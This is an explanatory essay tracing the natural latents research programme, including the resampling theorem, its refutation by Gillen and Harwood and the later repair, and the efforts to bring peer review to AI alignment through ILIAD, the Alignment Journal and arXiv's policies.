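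The critics' most technical complaint was that several of the programme's key claims had no proof, though they did not refute any theorem. They also pointed out that the theorems described systems in the limit of infinitely many variables, whereas people and machines form abstractions of finite things.

Other objections were philosophical. The definitions depend on how someone divides the world into variables, and there are several reasonable ways to do that. A physicist can describe a cloud of particles by the position of each one, or by the cloud's centre of mass and each particle's distance from it. If changing the description changes the abstractions, it is hard to call them natural. The theorems also covered only what information an abstraction contains, not how a mind would represent it.

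Chan, Lang and Jenner also questioned the programme's motivation. Wentworth had announced the programme as a way to test the hypothesis, but almost two years later nobody had run a major experiment. The three critics were not convinced that agent foundations needed a theory of abstraction first, and thought such a theory was unlikely to make the rest of alignment research much faster.

Wentworth accepted much of this. He agreed that the results ignored representation and that the infinite limit was the wrong setting, and he admitted that he had been overexcited when he made one of the unsupported claims. He disputed the objection about variables, arguing that physical influences are local, so there is a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, and nobody would choose variables that mix five distant patches of space. One of the critics doubted that this was enough, because a long series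 of small local changes to a description can add up to a global one.

Wentworth and the critic disagreed most about how careful a theorist should be. Wentworth thought academics add formal detail to make their work easy to defend, often before they know which formal setting is right. He preferred to sketch a proof until he knew the right setting, and did not think it important to help readers find mistakes in parts he expected to replace. The critic agreed about academics but thought more precision would get Wentworth to true results sooner. The critic also warned that some people think about important problems for years without producing anything others can use.

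Wentworth said that outsiders should not expect to find the motivation for the programme clear. In his view, people see the need for a theory of abstraction only after trying to solve problems in agent foundations and failing repeatedly for lack of one. This may accurately describe his own experience, but it includes nothing a sceptic could check.

Another reader, who had spent part of the previous year studying the programme, praised Wentworth's ambition and intuitions but thought his technical ideas were oversold. The forum's readers evidently valued the critique itself, which reached 246 karma.

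Unlike the work the critics had reviewed, Wentworth's later work dealt with finite systems and gave explicit limits on the errors. Little of that change can be credited to the critique, because he said in his reply that finite approximations had already been a major focus for a couple of months. He later conceded that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected when he wrote the original posts, and that the critics' instincts might have been better than his.

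### Natural latents

The central idea of the later work is the natural latent. A latent is a variable that someone uses to explain observations but does not observe directly. Suppose you roll a die of unknown bias 1,000 times and treat the first 500 rolls and the last 500 as two observations, X₁ and X₂. The bias is a latent, usually written Λ. It satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. If you know exactly how biased the die is, seeing the first 500 rolls does not help you to predict the rest.
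- **Redundancy:** either observation alone tells you about as much about Λ as both together. Each batch of 500 rolls gives roughly the same estimate of the bias.

A latent that satisfies both conditions is natural. Many variables satisfy only one. A copy of the first 500 rolls is a mediator, because once you have it, seeing X₁ adds nothing. But it is not redundant, because the last 500 rolls do not reveal the exact order of the first 500. A constant, such as the number 7, is redundant because you know it whichever batch you see, but it is not a mediator, because it does not explain why both batches contain so many sixes.

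In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell use these conditions to ask when one mind's concepts must be translatable into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two variables, X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between the variables. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. Naturalness is sufficient because everything the variables have in common must pass through Bob's latent, and Alice's can be worked out from either variable, so it can be worked out from his. It is necessary because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice's must be a function of each.

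Redundancy comes in a weaker and a stronger form. The bias of the die is a "stochastic" natural latent, because both batches give similar estimates of it but neither reveals it exactly. A "deterministic" natural latent is one that each observation almost fully determines. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines this as the latent having close to zero entropy, or average uncertainty, given either observation.

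Rounding can turn the first kind into the second. Wentworth and Lorell describe Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Neither batch reveals the exact bias, but both will usually favour the same side. If every bias was equally likely at the start, seeing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, compared with one bit for two equally likely options.

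### The resampling theorem

Wentworth and Lorell suspected that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is nearly as good. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. They spent most of the next four months working on the problem themselves, and in August they announced that they had solved it in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (the symbol ∃ means "there exists"). Their proof began with a step called resampling, which they had posted separately the day before.

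To resample the bias of the die, you work out how likely each bias is from the last 500 rolls (X₂) alone, then draw one bias, Λ′, at random from those probabilities. Once you know X₂, the first 500 rolls (X₁) add no information about Λ′, because you didn't use them to draw it. One half of the redundancy condition therefore holds perfectly. The other half, still to be checked, is that X₁ alone is about as informative about Λ′ as both batches together.

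The earlier *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* resampled the observations instead of the latent. Its proof needed at least three observations, and it included an invitation to readers to find a proof that worked for two.

They measured errors with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum runs over every outcome x. It gives the average penalty for predicting with Q when the outcomes come from P, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. The order of P and Q matters. If a coin is fair and your model gives heads a 90% chance, the divergence is about 0.51. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time and your model gives heads a 50% chance, it is about 0.37.

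Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, assumed that the original latent satisfied both halves of the redundancy condition to within some error ε. In symbols, with P[Λ|X₂] for the probabilities of Λ given X₂ alone:

- D(P[X₁, X₂, Λ] ‖ P[X₁, X₂] P[Λ|X₂]) ≤ ε
- D(P[X₁, X₂, Λ] ‖ P[X₁, X₂] P[Λ|X₁]) ≤ ε

The theorem was that after resampling from X₂, the first error is zero and the second is at most 9ε. The proof had three steps:

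1. **Scale the errors down.** Replace Λ with a new latent that equals Λ with some small probability and is otherwise a meaningless constant. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, every error becomes 1,000 times smaller. Any counterexample would therefore have a scaled-down version in which all the errors are tiny, so it should be enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors.
2. **Switch to ordinary distance.** When two distributions are very close, their KL divergence is approximately 2Σ(√P − √Q)². This is twice the square of an ordinary straight-line distance between the lists of square roots, known as the Hellinger distance.
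3. **Add up the distances.** Three short steps lead from the probabilities of Λ′ given both observations to its probabilities given X₁ alone. Each is at most √(ε/2) long on average, so the whole path is at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring this and doubling it gives 9ε.

Wentworth and Lorell also used a computer to search for bad cases. The worst case they accepted as genuine suggested a true limit of about 8ε, and they expected a better argument to bring it down to 4ε.

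The proof of the larger theorem relied on this result to start from a latent that met one condition exactly. It then turned to latents whose error on one condition could not be reduced without increasing their error on another. It showed that some values of such a latent make identical predictions, so they can be merged without loss, and that an observation then determines the merged latent. Wentworth and Lorell expected this theorem to be the foundation for nearly all their later work on natural latents.

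Readers were delighted, including one who had been less than excited by the programme's recent output and called this a meaningful step forward. The post about the larger theorem reached 127 karma, while the one containing the resampling proof had 68 and, after a month, only two comments. In the first, Jeremy Gillen said that the scaling step felt "like magic" and that he was a little suspicious of it, though everything else made sense to him. Wentworth replied in the second, explaining how he had found the trick.

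### Gillen and Harwood's objection

Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the $500 themselves, as part of a project at the research group Dovetail. When the proof appeared first, they decided to work through it and improve the limit of 9ε. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw, as they recall in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026).

They announced it in October in the comments under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The problem was using the first two steps together. Step 2 approximates the divergence by writing it as a series and keeping only the first two terms. That is safe if the later terms become negligible as the distributions get closer, and Wentworth and Lorell had assumed that scaling down would make this happen.

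Gillen considered an outcome with probability zp under one distribution and zq under the other, where z is the scale. Take p = 1 and q = 4. At z = 0.01 the probabilities are 1% and 4%, and their square roots differ by 0.1. At z = 0.0001 the square roots differ by only 0.01, so the distributions do seem to be converging. But the third term in the series depends on that difference divided by √z. As Gillen wrote it, the term is

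⅓ × ((√(4z) − √z) / √z)³ = ⅓ × 1³ = ⅓

and it stays at ⅓ however small z becomes. One probability is always four times the other, and shrinking both does nothing to change that.

They also had a counterexample to the theorem, a distribution for which the error after resampling was more than 10 times the larger of the two original errors. The theorem limited this ratio to 9, so it was false and its proof could not be repaired.

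Neither side had believed at first that such cases were real. Gillen had been "totally convinced" that his was a numerical error and spent a full day looking for it in his code, since he and Harwood had already checked the proof and were confident of every step. Wentworth and Lorell had found similar cases in their own search, with nearly all the probability on a single outcome, and had also dismissed them as numerical errors. Harwood and Gillen settled the matter by recalculating with software that keeps as many digits as the user asks for. That software later turned out to have a bug that occasionally lost precision, so they replaced it.

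### The updates

Wentworth and Lorell responded with numbered updates in the thread. In the first, Wentworth congratulated the two critics on checking properly but doubted that the flaw was fatal. The series multiplies each term by the probability of the outcome, so the troublesome term does go to zero as z shrinks.

This is correct, but the terms the proof kept go to zero just as fast. With p = 1 and q = 4, the true divergence for small z is about 1.61z, while the approximation gives 2z, which is about a quarter too high however small z is. When the first distribution gives an outcome a far higher probability than the second does, the true divergence can exceed the approximation by an arbitrarily large factor.

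By the next update they had accepted the objection. They wrote that the approximation works only when the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, and that scaling down does not bring it closer. They then adjusted the probabilities in the counterexample, some to around 10⁻⁹⁰, and showed that the ratio of the errors grows without limit as one of its parameters increases. No number could therefore replace the 9 to give a looser version of the theorem. Gillen said he and Harwood had tried to simplify the counterexample in this way and failed.

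In the next update, Wentworth and Lorell put the chance at over 80% that this was "a fundamental and fatal flaw" for a large part of their theory. They began looking for a different measure of error. One idea was to judge a latent only by its predictions about the observations. A commenter asked whether this would make the redundancy conditions trivial. It would, because changing how a latent depends on X₁ and X₂ doesn't change the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, so every latent would get a perfect score. Wentworth and Lorell agreed that the idea did not work in that form.

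Gillen saw less need for a new measure, because the failed proof's conclusion still looked true. He had spent much of a week looking for a counterexample to the larger theorem, and the best deterministic latent he found always had an error within a factor of two of the stochastic latent's.

Next they tried to show that one can impose several conditions on a distribution in turn and that the errors simply add up. Lorell disproved the most general version numerically. For the two redundancy conditions, however, a night of exchanges with a language model produced a proof. Let Q be the distribution that results from making Λ depend on X₁ alone, S the one that results from making it depend on X₂ alone, and R the result of imposing first one condition and then the other. They showed that

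D(P‖R) = D(P‖S) + D(S‖R), and D(S‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q)

so D(P‖R) is at most D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

This theorem is true, but it differs from the one that failed. It limits how far the final distribution is from the original one. The failed theorem was about how nearly the resampled latent satisfies the remaining condition, which is measured by averaging over the resampled probabilities. An outcome that is very rare under P hardly affects the distance between the distributions, but it may be common after resampling and dominate the error in the remaining condition.

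### A replacement theorem

On 31 October, about two weeks after the objection, Lorell posted a theorem that achieved what the old one was meant to, under a different measure of error. Lorell began the post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), by crediting Gillen and Harwood with showing that the earlier result was wrong.

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two:

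JS(U‖V) = ½ D(U‖M) + ½ D(V‖M), where M = (U + V)/2

The JS divergence between the fair coin and the 90% coin is about 0.10, in either order. If somebody picks one of the two coins at random, flips it and shows you the result, the JS divergence is the amount of information the result gives you about which coin it was.

The JS divergence suited Lorell's purpose because its square root obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour. KL divergence does not obey it, so the original proof had to convert to Hellinger distance before adding up the steps. With the new measure, Lorell could add them up directly, without needing the scaling trick or the approximation.

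Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the original errors on the two redundancy conditions and εₘ the error on mediation, all as JS divergences. If you resample the latent using X₁, the new errors are:

- zero on the first redundancy condition
- at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² on the second
- at most (2√ε₁ + √εₘ)² on mediation

None of them exceeds 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + εₘ), which is a simpler but looser limit. If all three original errors are 0.01, the more exact formulas give 0.09, which is nine times the original error and matches the old figure of 9. The new theorem also covers mediation, which the old one had left to the later proof.

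Lorell was unsure whether switching from KL divergence to JS divergence was legitimate. He and Wentworth had used KL divergence in almost all their earlier work and had strong intuitions about what it meant, whereas JS divergence looked "somewhat ad-hoc". He wanted a better reason for the switch than that it made the proof work.

Commenters discussed the same philosophical issue. One argued that KL divergence is asymmetric for a good reason, because it measures the loss from using a false model of a true distribution, and that anyone who wishes it were symmetric probably wants a different tool. This commenter didn't know what Wentworth and Lorell were using it for. Another explained that the theory predicts which concepts minds will converge on, that minds should prefer models that compress and predict well, and that KL divergence measures how far a model falls short of that. If that is right,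 the measure that made the theorem provable is further than KL divergence from what the programme set out to explain. A third commenter asked what "true" and "false" distributions could mean when the probabilities are only somebody's beliefs, which makes the case for KL divergence less clear.

Another commenter had seen the attention the earlier counterexample received and hoped to get easy credit by finding one to the new theorem. They pasted the post into Claude and had it write a program to search for one. The program found none, and the commenter admitted they had not read the code.

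This was weak evidence. Several of the first searches produced meaningless values, and Claude had to rewrite the program. The program also rounded very small probabilities up to one in ten billion. The most extreme counterexample to the old theorem had used probabilities around 10⁻⁹⁰, so a search with the same rounding would have missed it. Lorell's own numerical tests also found no violation, but the new theorem's short proof, which relies on standard inequalities, is a better reason to accept it.

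### What the error affected

The proof of the larger theorem failed along with the resampling result. Wentworth and Lorell added a note to the theorem saying that one step was invalid and that they had not been able to fix it.

*Natural Latents* was not affected in the same way. They had put it on the arXiv preprint server in September 2025, between the announcement and the refutation. Its theorems about Alice and Bob use KL divergence, but the proofs combine simple rules for adding up errors and never resample a latent. The independent post *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the paper's main theorem by another method, both for deterministic latents and for the stochastic latents in an earlier version.

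The failed theorem had influenced the paper's form, though. The March 2025 version used stochastic latents. In August, Wentworth and Lorell said they would largely abandon these, and that rewriting the paper for deterministic latents would remove its weakest parts. The September version used deterministic latents. Its theorems remained true, but there was no longer a proof that a deterministic latent exists wherever a good stochastic one does, so it was unclear how widely the theorems applied.

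### The critics take up the problem

After refuting the proof, Gillen and Harwood spent the following months trying to prove the larger theorem, which was by then a conjecture again. Harwood started with two latents that are always available. If X₁ and X₂ are nearly independent, a constant does well, because there is little for a latent to explain. If they are nearly identical, a copy of one of them does well, because the other almost determines it. The better of the two latents has an error of at most the smallest of three quantities: the information that X₁ and X₂ share, the uncertainty left in X₁ once you know X₂, and the uncertainty left in X₂ once you know X₁.

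They hoped to prove that a stochastic latent could not do much better than that. A commenter on their January 2026 report showed that this plan could not work in general. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of random bits with identical first halves and unrelated second halves. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, yet all three of Harwood's quantities are large. Harwood and Gillen thanked the commenter for pointing this out.

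They had more success with a special case. For two variables that each take two values with equal probability, they almost had a proof that the best deterministic latent is at most about 1.82 times worse than the best stochastic one. They searched larger cases and found nothing reliably worse. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the general problem within a year or two.

Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell announced a computer-checked proof of the conjecture after about a month of work with language models. The proof measures errors by KL divergence, as in the original conjecture, and establishes that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Lorell called the proof unfit for people to read and didn't try to explain it in prose. Within weeks, readers using AI systems had lowered the factor to below 100,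 and one of them had extended the result to any number of observations. Numerical evidence suggests that the true factor is about 2.

A reader asked why such a simple statement had been so hard to prove, and whether some intermediate theory was missing or the conjecture itself was unnatural. Lorell had no idea, but hoped that a simpler proof would help. Another reader, who had spent a lot of computing power on improving the result, did not think it was especially important to the natural abstractions programme compared with much else. Chan, Lang and Jenner had raised a similar question in 2023, and improving the constant does not answer it.

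### A repair

Gillen and Harwood's objection led to a repair, although at one point it looked likely to change a core definition. When Wentworth and Lorell gave their estimate of over 80%, they were ready to give up the measure of error on which they had built the theory, and the JS theorem was a step towards doing so. But they kept asking whether stochastic latents imply deterministic ones, and the 2026 proof answered that question using the old measure.

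The critics almost certainly prompted the repair. Lorell credited them by name, the work changed within days, and no new job, grant or rival result would otherwise explain it. The 2023 critique raised larger issues and persuaded Wentworth on several, but he was already working on the only one he visibly acted on.

The speed of the response is less impressive when measured from the start, because a false theorem stood for about eight weeks while readers congratulated its authors. A second theorem depended on it. Voting did not help to expose the error. Two people who had their own reason to check every line refuted the theorem, and a British government research agency was paying for Harwood's share of the work.

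## 2021 to 2026: attempts to add organised peer review

The false resampling theorem stood for eight weeks partly because nobody on LessWrong had a duty to check it, whereas a journal editor would have asked someone to. In 2021, four years before that error, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi proposed on the Alignment Forum that the field have its own journal. He and others have since tried several ways to arrange such checks while keeping some of the speed of a forum.

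### Shimi's proposal

Shimi noted that some of the field's main papers, including *Logical Induction*, were hard to get accepted at machine learning venues. Authors who published only on the forum or on arXiv seldom got deep feedback. He thought the only real reviewing by people who knew the subject happened in private Google documents, where researchers commented on each other's drafts. Readers could not see those comments, and newcomers without contacts got none.

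Shimi's "Journal of AI Alignment" would have had an editor from each of the large research groups, and perhaps some independent researchers. He wanted at least one reviewer of each paper to come from a different part of the field. With each submission, authors would have had to explain how their research helped to align AI, as funders had demanded of MIRI. They would also have had to write a separate document about any danger in publishing the research.

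He also wanted to publish the reviews under the reviewers' names, arguing that a small field cannot keep reviewers anonymous anyway. By the end of his PhD he could usually tell who had reviewed his papers, because so few people knew enough to discuss the details. He admitted that named reviewers might be too polite to reject a friend's bad paper, but he thought forum users already criticised each other openly.

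A commenter who had published in physics replied that peer review had given them one useful piece of feedback, which pointed out a typo in an equation. They said the rest was about whether the work deserved to be published. The commenter later became more open to thinking peer review could be good if people did it properly.

Others doubted that a new journal would have enough prestige to be useful. One had heard safety researchers say that a paper was probably not worth reading because it had come out in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence. Another advised waiting a year and a half to three years because the big AI conferences were becoming more open to safety work. They had accepted about ten safety papers in the past year, and their authors would be reviewing the next year's submissions. A third saw a paradox in using a journal to give prestige to work that people had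 picked for its lack of prestige. This commenter argued that researchers worried about AI risk often choose a subject because academics neglect it, and that they and their funders move on once it becomes respectable.

In a later discussion of a similar plan, a critic worried mainly that it would divide readers' attention. The critic wanted the forums to link to all relevant work so that nobody had to follow dozens of separate sites.

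One commenter who replied to Shimi questioned whether he was asking for review at all. They argued that academic review is mostly quality control, and that reviewers rarely offer the kind of feedback that moves a field forward, which is more like "combine your X with this Y". The commenter also explained why the forum often failed to provide such feedback. They would go months without reading the site, to avoid distraction, and then had little motivation to comment on a post that was two months old.

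### Reviewing posts on the forum

In the same thread, Shimi suggested a smaller first step. Anyone who reviewed a forum post would earn a token, which they could spend on a review of their own work. Newcomers could earn their first token by writing a clear summary of somebody else's research.

He also took part in a trial. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret say they wanted a better idea of what peer review for AI alignment would look like. They chose the first two posts to review by asking people what they wanted reviewed.

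Under one of the reviews, a commenter asked whether authors could refuse to be reviewed. The commenter wrote that some accomplished people already avoided posting because they feared for their reputations, and that an author's friends would read a review on the forum. The commenter added that a prominent bad review might discourage people from sharing rough ideas, one of the things a forum is good for. One of the reviewers answered that anyone who publishes in an open forum should value a thoughtful review, but agreed to make a habit of telling authors beforehand.

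After the trial, during LessWrong's annual Review of posts from 2021, one of the site's administrators reported that many people still wished the field had more of a review process, and encouraged them to use the Review for this purpose.

### Importance and detail

The commenter who thought forum users engaged poorly with details expected reviewers to repeat old arguments about whether the work was worth doing. The commenter did give authors detailed feedback, mostly on papers and in private. Making it public would have taken perhaps ten times as much work, because they would have had to write for people with very different backgrounds and hold themselves to a higher standard.

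Another user thought forum discussions did plenty to judge whether work is important but little to check whether its details are right. The first commenter added that academic reviewers usually concentrate on the details, and ask little more about importance than whether academics already take the problem seriously. If they are right, forum users ask for motivation and raise philosophical objections more readily than technical ones. The resampling post fits this pattern, since it drew hardly any comments while arguments about the Bomb case went on for years. But readers did check Slepnev's proofs closely in 2010 and 2011, when a small group of enthusiasts was working on the same problems. So a forum can attract good technical reviewers, but only when some happen to be interested.

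Commenters also disagreed about whether reviewers would catch many mistakes. The sceptic thought reviewers would need to reason better than the authors. Another commenter replied that reviewers need only make different mistakes. The sceptic agreed but still did not expect them to catch much. The resampling episode supports the reply, because Gillen and Harwood at first misread their counterexample just as Wentworth and Lorell had, but kept checking.

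Some researchers saw no problem to solve, because people in the field were already good at sending drafts to their peers and the forum provided the rest of the feedback. A commenter who had been considering a journal doubted this, arguing that criticism between people who think differently is uncomfortable to receive and hard work to give, so researchers will probably ask for and offer too little of it. The commenter wanted to pay reviewers, reject unsuitable papers within a week and return first reviews within two weeks.

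Recruiting reviewers from outside the forum's usual circle would also have been hard. In another discussion, a commenter argued that the Alignment Forum had failed in its aim of attracting a wider range of researchers from companies such as OpenAI. Those researchers disagreed with the regulars about what counts as good work and how to publish it, and the commenter expected most of them to find reviewing there not worth their time.

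### The Proceedings of ILIAD

The theorists who organised ILIAD, the conference that Wentworth had praised, were the first to produce a regular publication. About 120 people attended the first meeting in August and September 2024, and the organisers then published nine of the workshop papers. *Proceedings of ILIAD*, their 2025 account of the project, says this took more than eight months, which they called "silly", and sets a two-month limit for future issues.

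The organisers asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random. People therefore often reviewed work outside their expertise, which removed one of the main advantages of having an editor. The organisers also listed as problems their own inexperience with reviewing, the difficulty of keeping to a consistent standard, and the amount of work for people who had other priorities. But they received enough submissions, which had been their main worry, and they thought the overall quality was good.

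Reviewers for the second issue, tied to the August 2025 conference ODYSSEY, could earn about $200 for a useful review and about $400 for an unusually good one, whether or not it was favourable. Submissions were public, and anyone could send the editor a review without an invitation and be eligible for payment. Reviewers and authors then discussed the paper in private.

One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", which appeared beside the authors' abstract. The organisers thought a journal wastes most of a reviewer's work if it tells readers only that a paper was accepted. They asked for the abstract the reviewer would have liked to read before starting, including the paper's weaknesses and its relation to earlier work.

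Demski's paper for ODYSSEY shows what this can add. It defines the "fair" decision problems that, as he had conceded in 2019, the paper on functional decision theory left undefined, and it asks when an updateless agent would choose to keep its own decision theory. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann wrote and signed the reviewer abstract, which the Alignment Journal later published as a sample. Herrmann explains that Demski proves two main results:

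- In certain fair problems, an updateless agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.
- Under further conditions, that trust is self-fulfilling, so the agent is right to have it.

Herrmann then warns that the theorems rely on strong assumptions, that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic", and that the framework suits updateless theories too well to settle their dispute with the alternatives. A reader of MacAskill's critique would want to know this, and would otherwise have had to work it out from a dense paper or a long thread. An anonymous reviewer of another paper, about wide neural networks, described its result as a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known ones.

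The organisers expected authors and reviewers to argue over these abstracts, but very few did. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors afterwards. The conference also imposed deadlines, so it is hard to tell how much the money helped. The whole process cost about $850 per paper, with two or three reviews each.

### A journal with paid reviewers

In 2026, managing editors Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced a permanent journal, the Alignment Journal, with help from the ILIAD team. Its founders justify it partly by the weaknesses of forums. They grant that posting online is extremely fast and that a few papers attract deep scrutiny, but they argue that expert review is often missing for all but the most popular work.

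They plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper. One possible schedule starts with $100 plus $20 a page and doubles this for an excellent review. It then adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline, and $300 for a reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper, an ordinary review that arrived a week early without the abstract would earn $600. An excellent one that arrived two weeks early with the abstract would earn $1,500. A reviewer who spent 20 hours on the paper, about as long as Gillen and Harwood needed to find the flaw in the resampling proof, would earn $30 an hour for the first review and $75 for the second. The speed bonus discourages reviewers from taking another week to check a suspicious step, but the quality bonus for a paper of this length is $500, five times the bonus for finishing a week earlier.

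The founders expect to spend about $3,000 a paper, and compare this with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce. They acknowledge that payment could start disputes over quality or tempt editors to favour their friends. Some government employees and foreign students cannot accept the money, so the journal will let reviewers give it to charity.

The founders chose a middle course on anonymity between Shimi's plan and ordinary academic practice. Reviewers remain anonymous during the confidential discussion, and the journal names them by default if it accepts the paper. Authors who cannot agree with the reviewers on the wording of the reviewer abstract may withdraw. Readers will be able to work out that the journal considered a paper and never published it, but they will not see the discussion that led to that outcome. On LessWrong, by contrast, anyone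 could read the objection to the resampling theorem and each failed attempt to answer it. Under the journal's tentative rules, reviewers could still post their own comments elsewhere.

The Alignment Journal favours theory. Its editors ask for claims that would still matter after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", and they list agent foundations and decision theory among the subjects they especially welcome. They also want more negative results, including counterexamples and refutations of published work, so the journal could publish an objection like Gillen and Harwood's as a standalone paper. They will reject without review essays about research agendas that do not make a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

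The new journal's reviewers will judge whether a paper is correct, whether it gives insight into intelligent systems, and whether it is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Shimi had wanted authors to explain how their work would make AI safer, but the journal's founders did not think an academic venue could judge long-term effects on the world with much confidence. A reviewer could therefore approve a theorem without asking the question that Dewey put to Soares.

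Eight senior editors decide what to publish. They include Vanessa Kosoy, who defended theories of rationality against Ngo. The seven advisers include Christiano, Hutter, Aaronson and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. Several of these people have long taken part in the forum discussions, so creating the journal will not by itself free authors from judges who share their assumptions. The journal's plan to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines may help more.

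### Speculative philosophy

The first question under the LessWrong announcement was whether the journal would accept very abstract philosophy, including work that was not yet clear even to its author. The commenter believed that most of the key questions in alignment were philosophical and progress on them sometimes meant leaving behind everything the community regarded as solid.

One of the organisers answered that the journal could review a subject well only if it had a good editor for it. They also thought that publishing in fields with less objective standards was risky for a new technical journal, which could be hurt early on by seeming even slightly lacking in rigour. They said separate sections for mathematics, experiments and philosophy might help but would be hard to manage so early. Still, the organiser saw no point in a journal that excluded the most important work, and invited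 the commenter to collect examples of papers it should accept. The commenter suggested Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, and conceded that their own writing was too speculative to submit.

The journal's scope, published in September, includes moral philosophy and metaethics, and the editors will accept a conceptual argument if it is "precise enough to be wrong". MacAskill's critique of functional decision theory could qualify, because it has definite cases and a stated principle. The scope probably excludes half-formed ideas like the one Nesov spread across LessWrong comments in 2009, before Dai turned it into a theory. Researchers will still need somewhere to discuss such ideas, even if the journal succeeds.

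### AI reviewers

The Alignment Journal will let authors and reviewers use AI freely, provided they take responsibility for what they submit and reviewers disclose their use of it. The editors plan to use language models to find suitable reviewers in other fields and to flag mistakes that an editor can check quickly. They also intend to buy AI reviews of some papers, at about $30 each, and to show them to the human reviewers only after those reviewers have submitted their own reports, so that the AI reviews do not influence their opinions.

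The best evidence they found came from AAAI-26, a large AI conference that gave each of its 22,977 submissions one AI review for less than a dollar a paper. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and conference reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures. The largest difference, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to +2, was in spotting technical errors. The most common complaint was poor judgement about whether a paper was new or important. Only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation. The survey was voluntary, and the models are now at least a year old. Still, the AI reviews were strongest on technical errors, which forum commenters are said to neglect, and weakest on importance, which they discuss at length.

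### A proposed code of practice

Navaie proposed a different remedy in July 2026. His "Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment" has eight principles, including independent verification and a structured record of what remains uncertain. Journals, funders and laboratories could score papers against the code on a three-level scale. Four levels of disclosure would let researchers withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details while still allowing somebody to check their claims.

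The pilot study that found no independent checks in ten alignment papers also found that nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and only one met the standard for openness. In a separate audit of eight papers, agreement between scores was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That suggests people can apply the code consistently, but not that papers that follow it contain fewer errors.

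The code is aimed at claims that an AI system is safe, and agent foundations is not among the four research areas in Navaie's sampling plan. Independent verification of a theorem usually means that someone else has checked the proof.

### The journal opens

The journal's editors invited their first submissions in September 2026, about five months after the earliest date the organisers had suggested. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that it was open for submissions. The organisers hope eventually to publish papers about a month after receiving them, though they did not expect to be that fast at first.

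On the day of the announcement, the Alignment Journal's homepage listed four papers under review. One extends a theorem that any sufficiently general and nearly optimal agent must contain a model of its environment, and that an outsider could roughly reconstruct this model by questioning the agent. The earlier proof covered only agents that never act at random and can observe everything around them, and the new paper removes both restrictions. Another gives conditions under which a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve an AI agent's actions even though none of the reviewers is fully aligned.

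Anyone could nominate themselves to review these papers through a link beside each one. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total but had only three, and two papers had none.

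## How mathematicians filter preprints, 2010 to 2026, and how the forums differ

The Alignment Journal opened with too few reviewers for its papers, a shortage familiar to mathematicians. Like LessWrong users, most mathematicians publish before review. They put a paper online months or years before a referee finishes with it, and in the meantime colleagues read it, use it or ignore it.

### Who may post

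Most mathematicians use arXiv, a server that holds nearly 3 million preprints and receives more than 20,000 new ones a month, according to Slashdot. Its moderators check that a submission looks like research and fits its chosen subject area, but they do not referee it. An author who is new to a subject also needs an endorsement, meant to show that they belong to the research community.

Until recently, a university email address was usually enough for a first-time author to submit to arXiv. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that since 21 January 2026, first-time authors have needed an established arXiv author in the same field to vouch for them. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described the change as an attempt to stem a rise in fraudulent submissions. According to *Math Endorsement*, mathematicians may still be approved automatically if they have an institutional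 email address and have claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author submitted.

arXiv had already tightened its practice for computer science in October 2025. Under the rule in *Attention Authors* (2025), authors of review articles and position papers (the academic equivalent of opinion pieces) must first get them through peer review at a journal or conference. arXiv explained that language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write", as 404 Media reported. In 2026 it added a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output they have not checked. Specialists in research integrity quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* approved of the ban but pointed out that there were few ways to enforce it.

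These rules can also keep out good work. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher says they told arXiv about a disability and asked for help with the endorsement requirement, and arXiv answered that it could not make exceptions. Since February 2026, arXiv has also required an English version of every paper, which a critic at idrissi.eu called "effectively a soft ban on non-English scientific publishing". The rule on position papers is the most likely to affect agent foundations, because some of the field's founding documents prove very little and instead argue that certain problems matter. If Soares and Fallenstein submitted their research agenda today, a moderator might well class it as a position paper.

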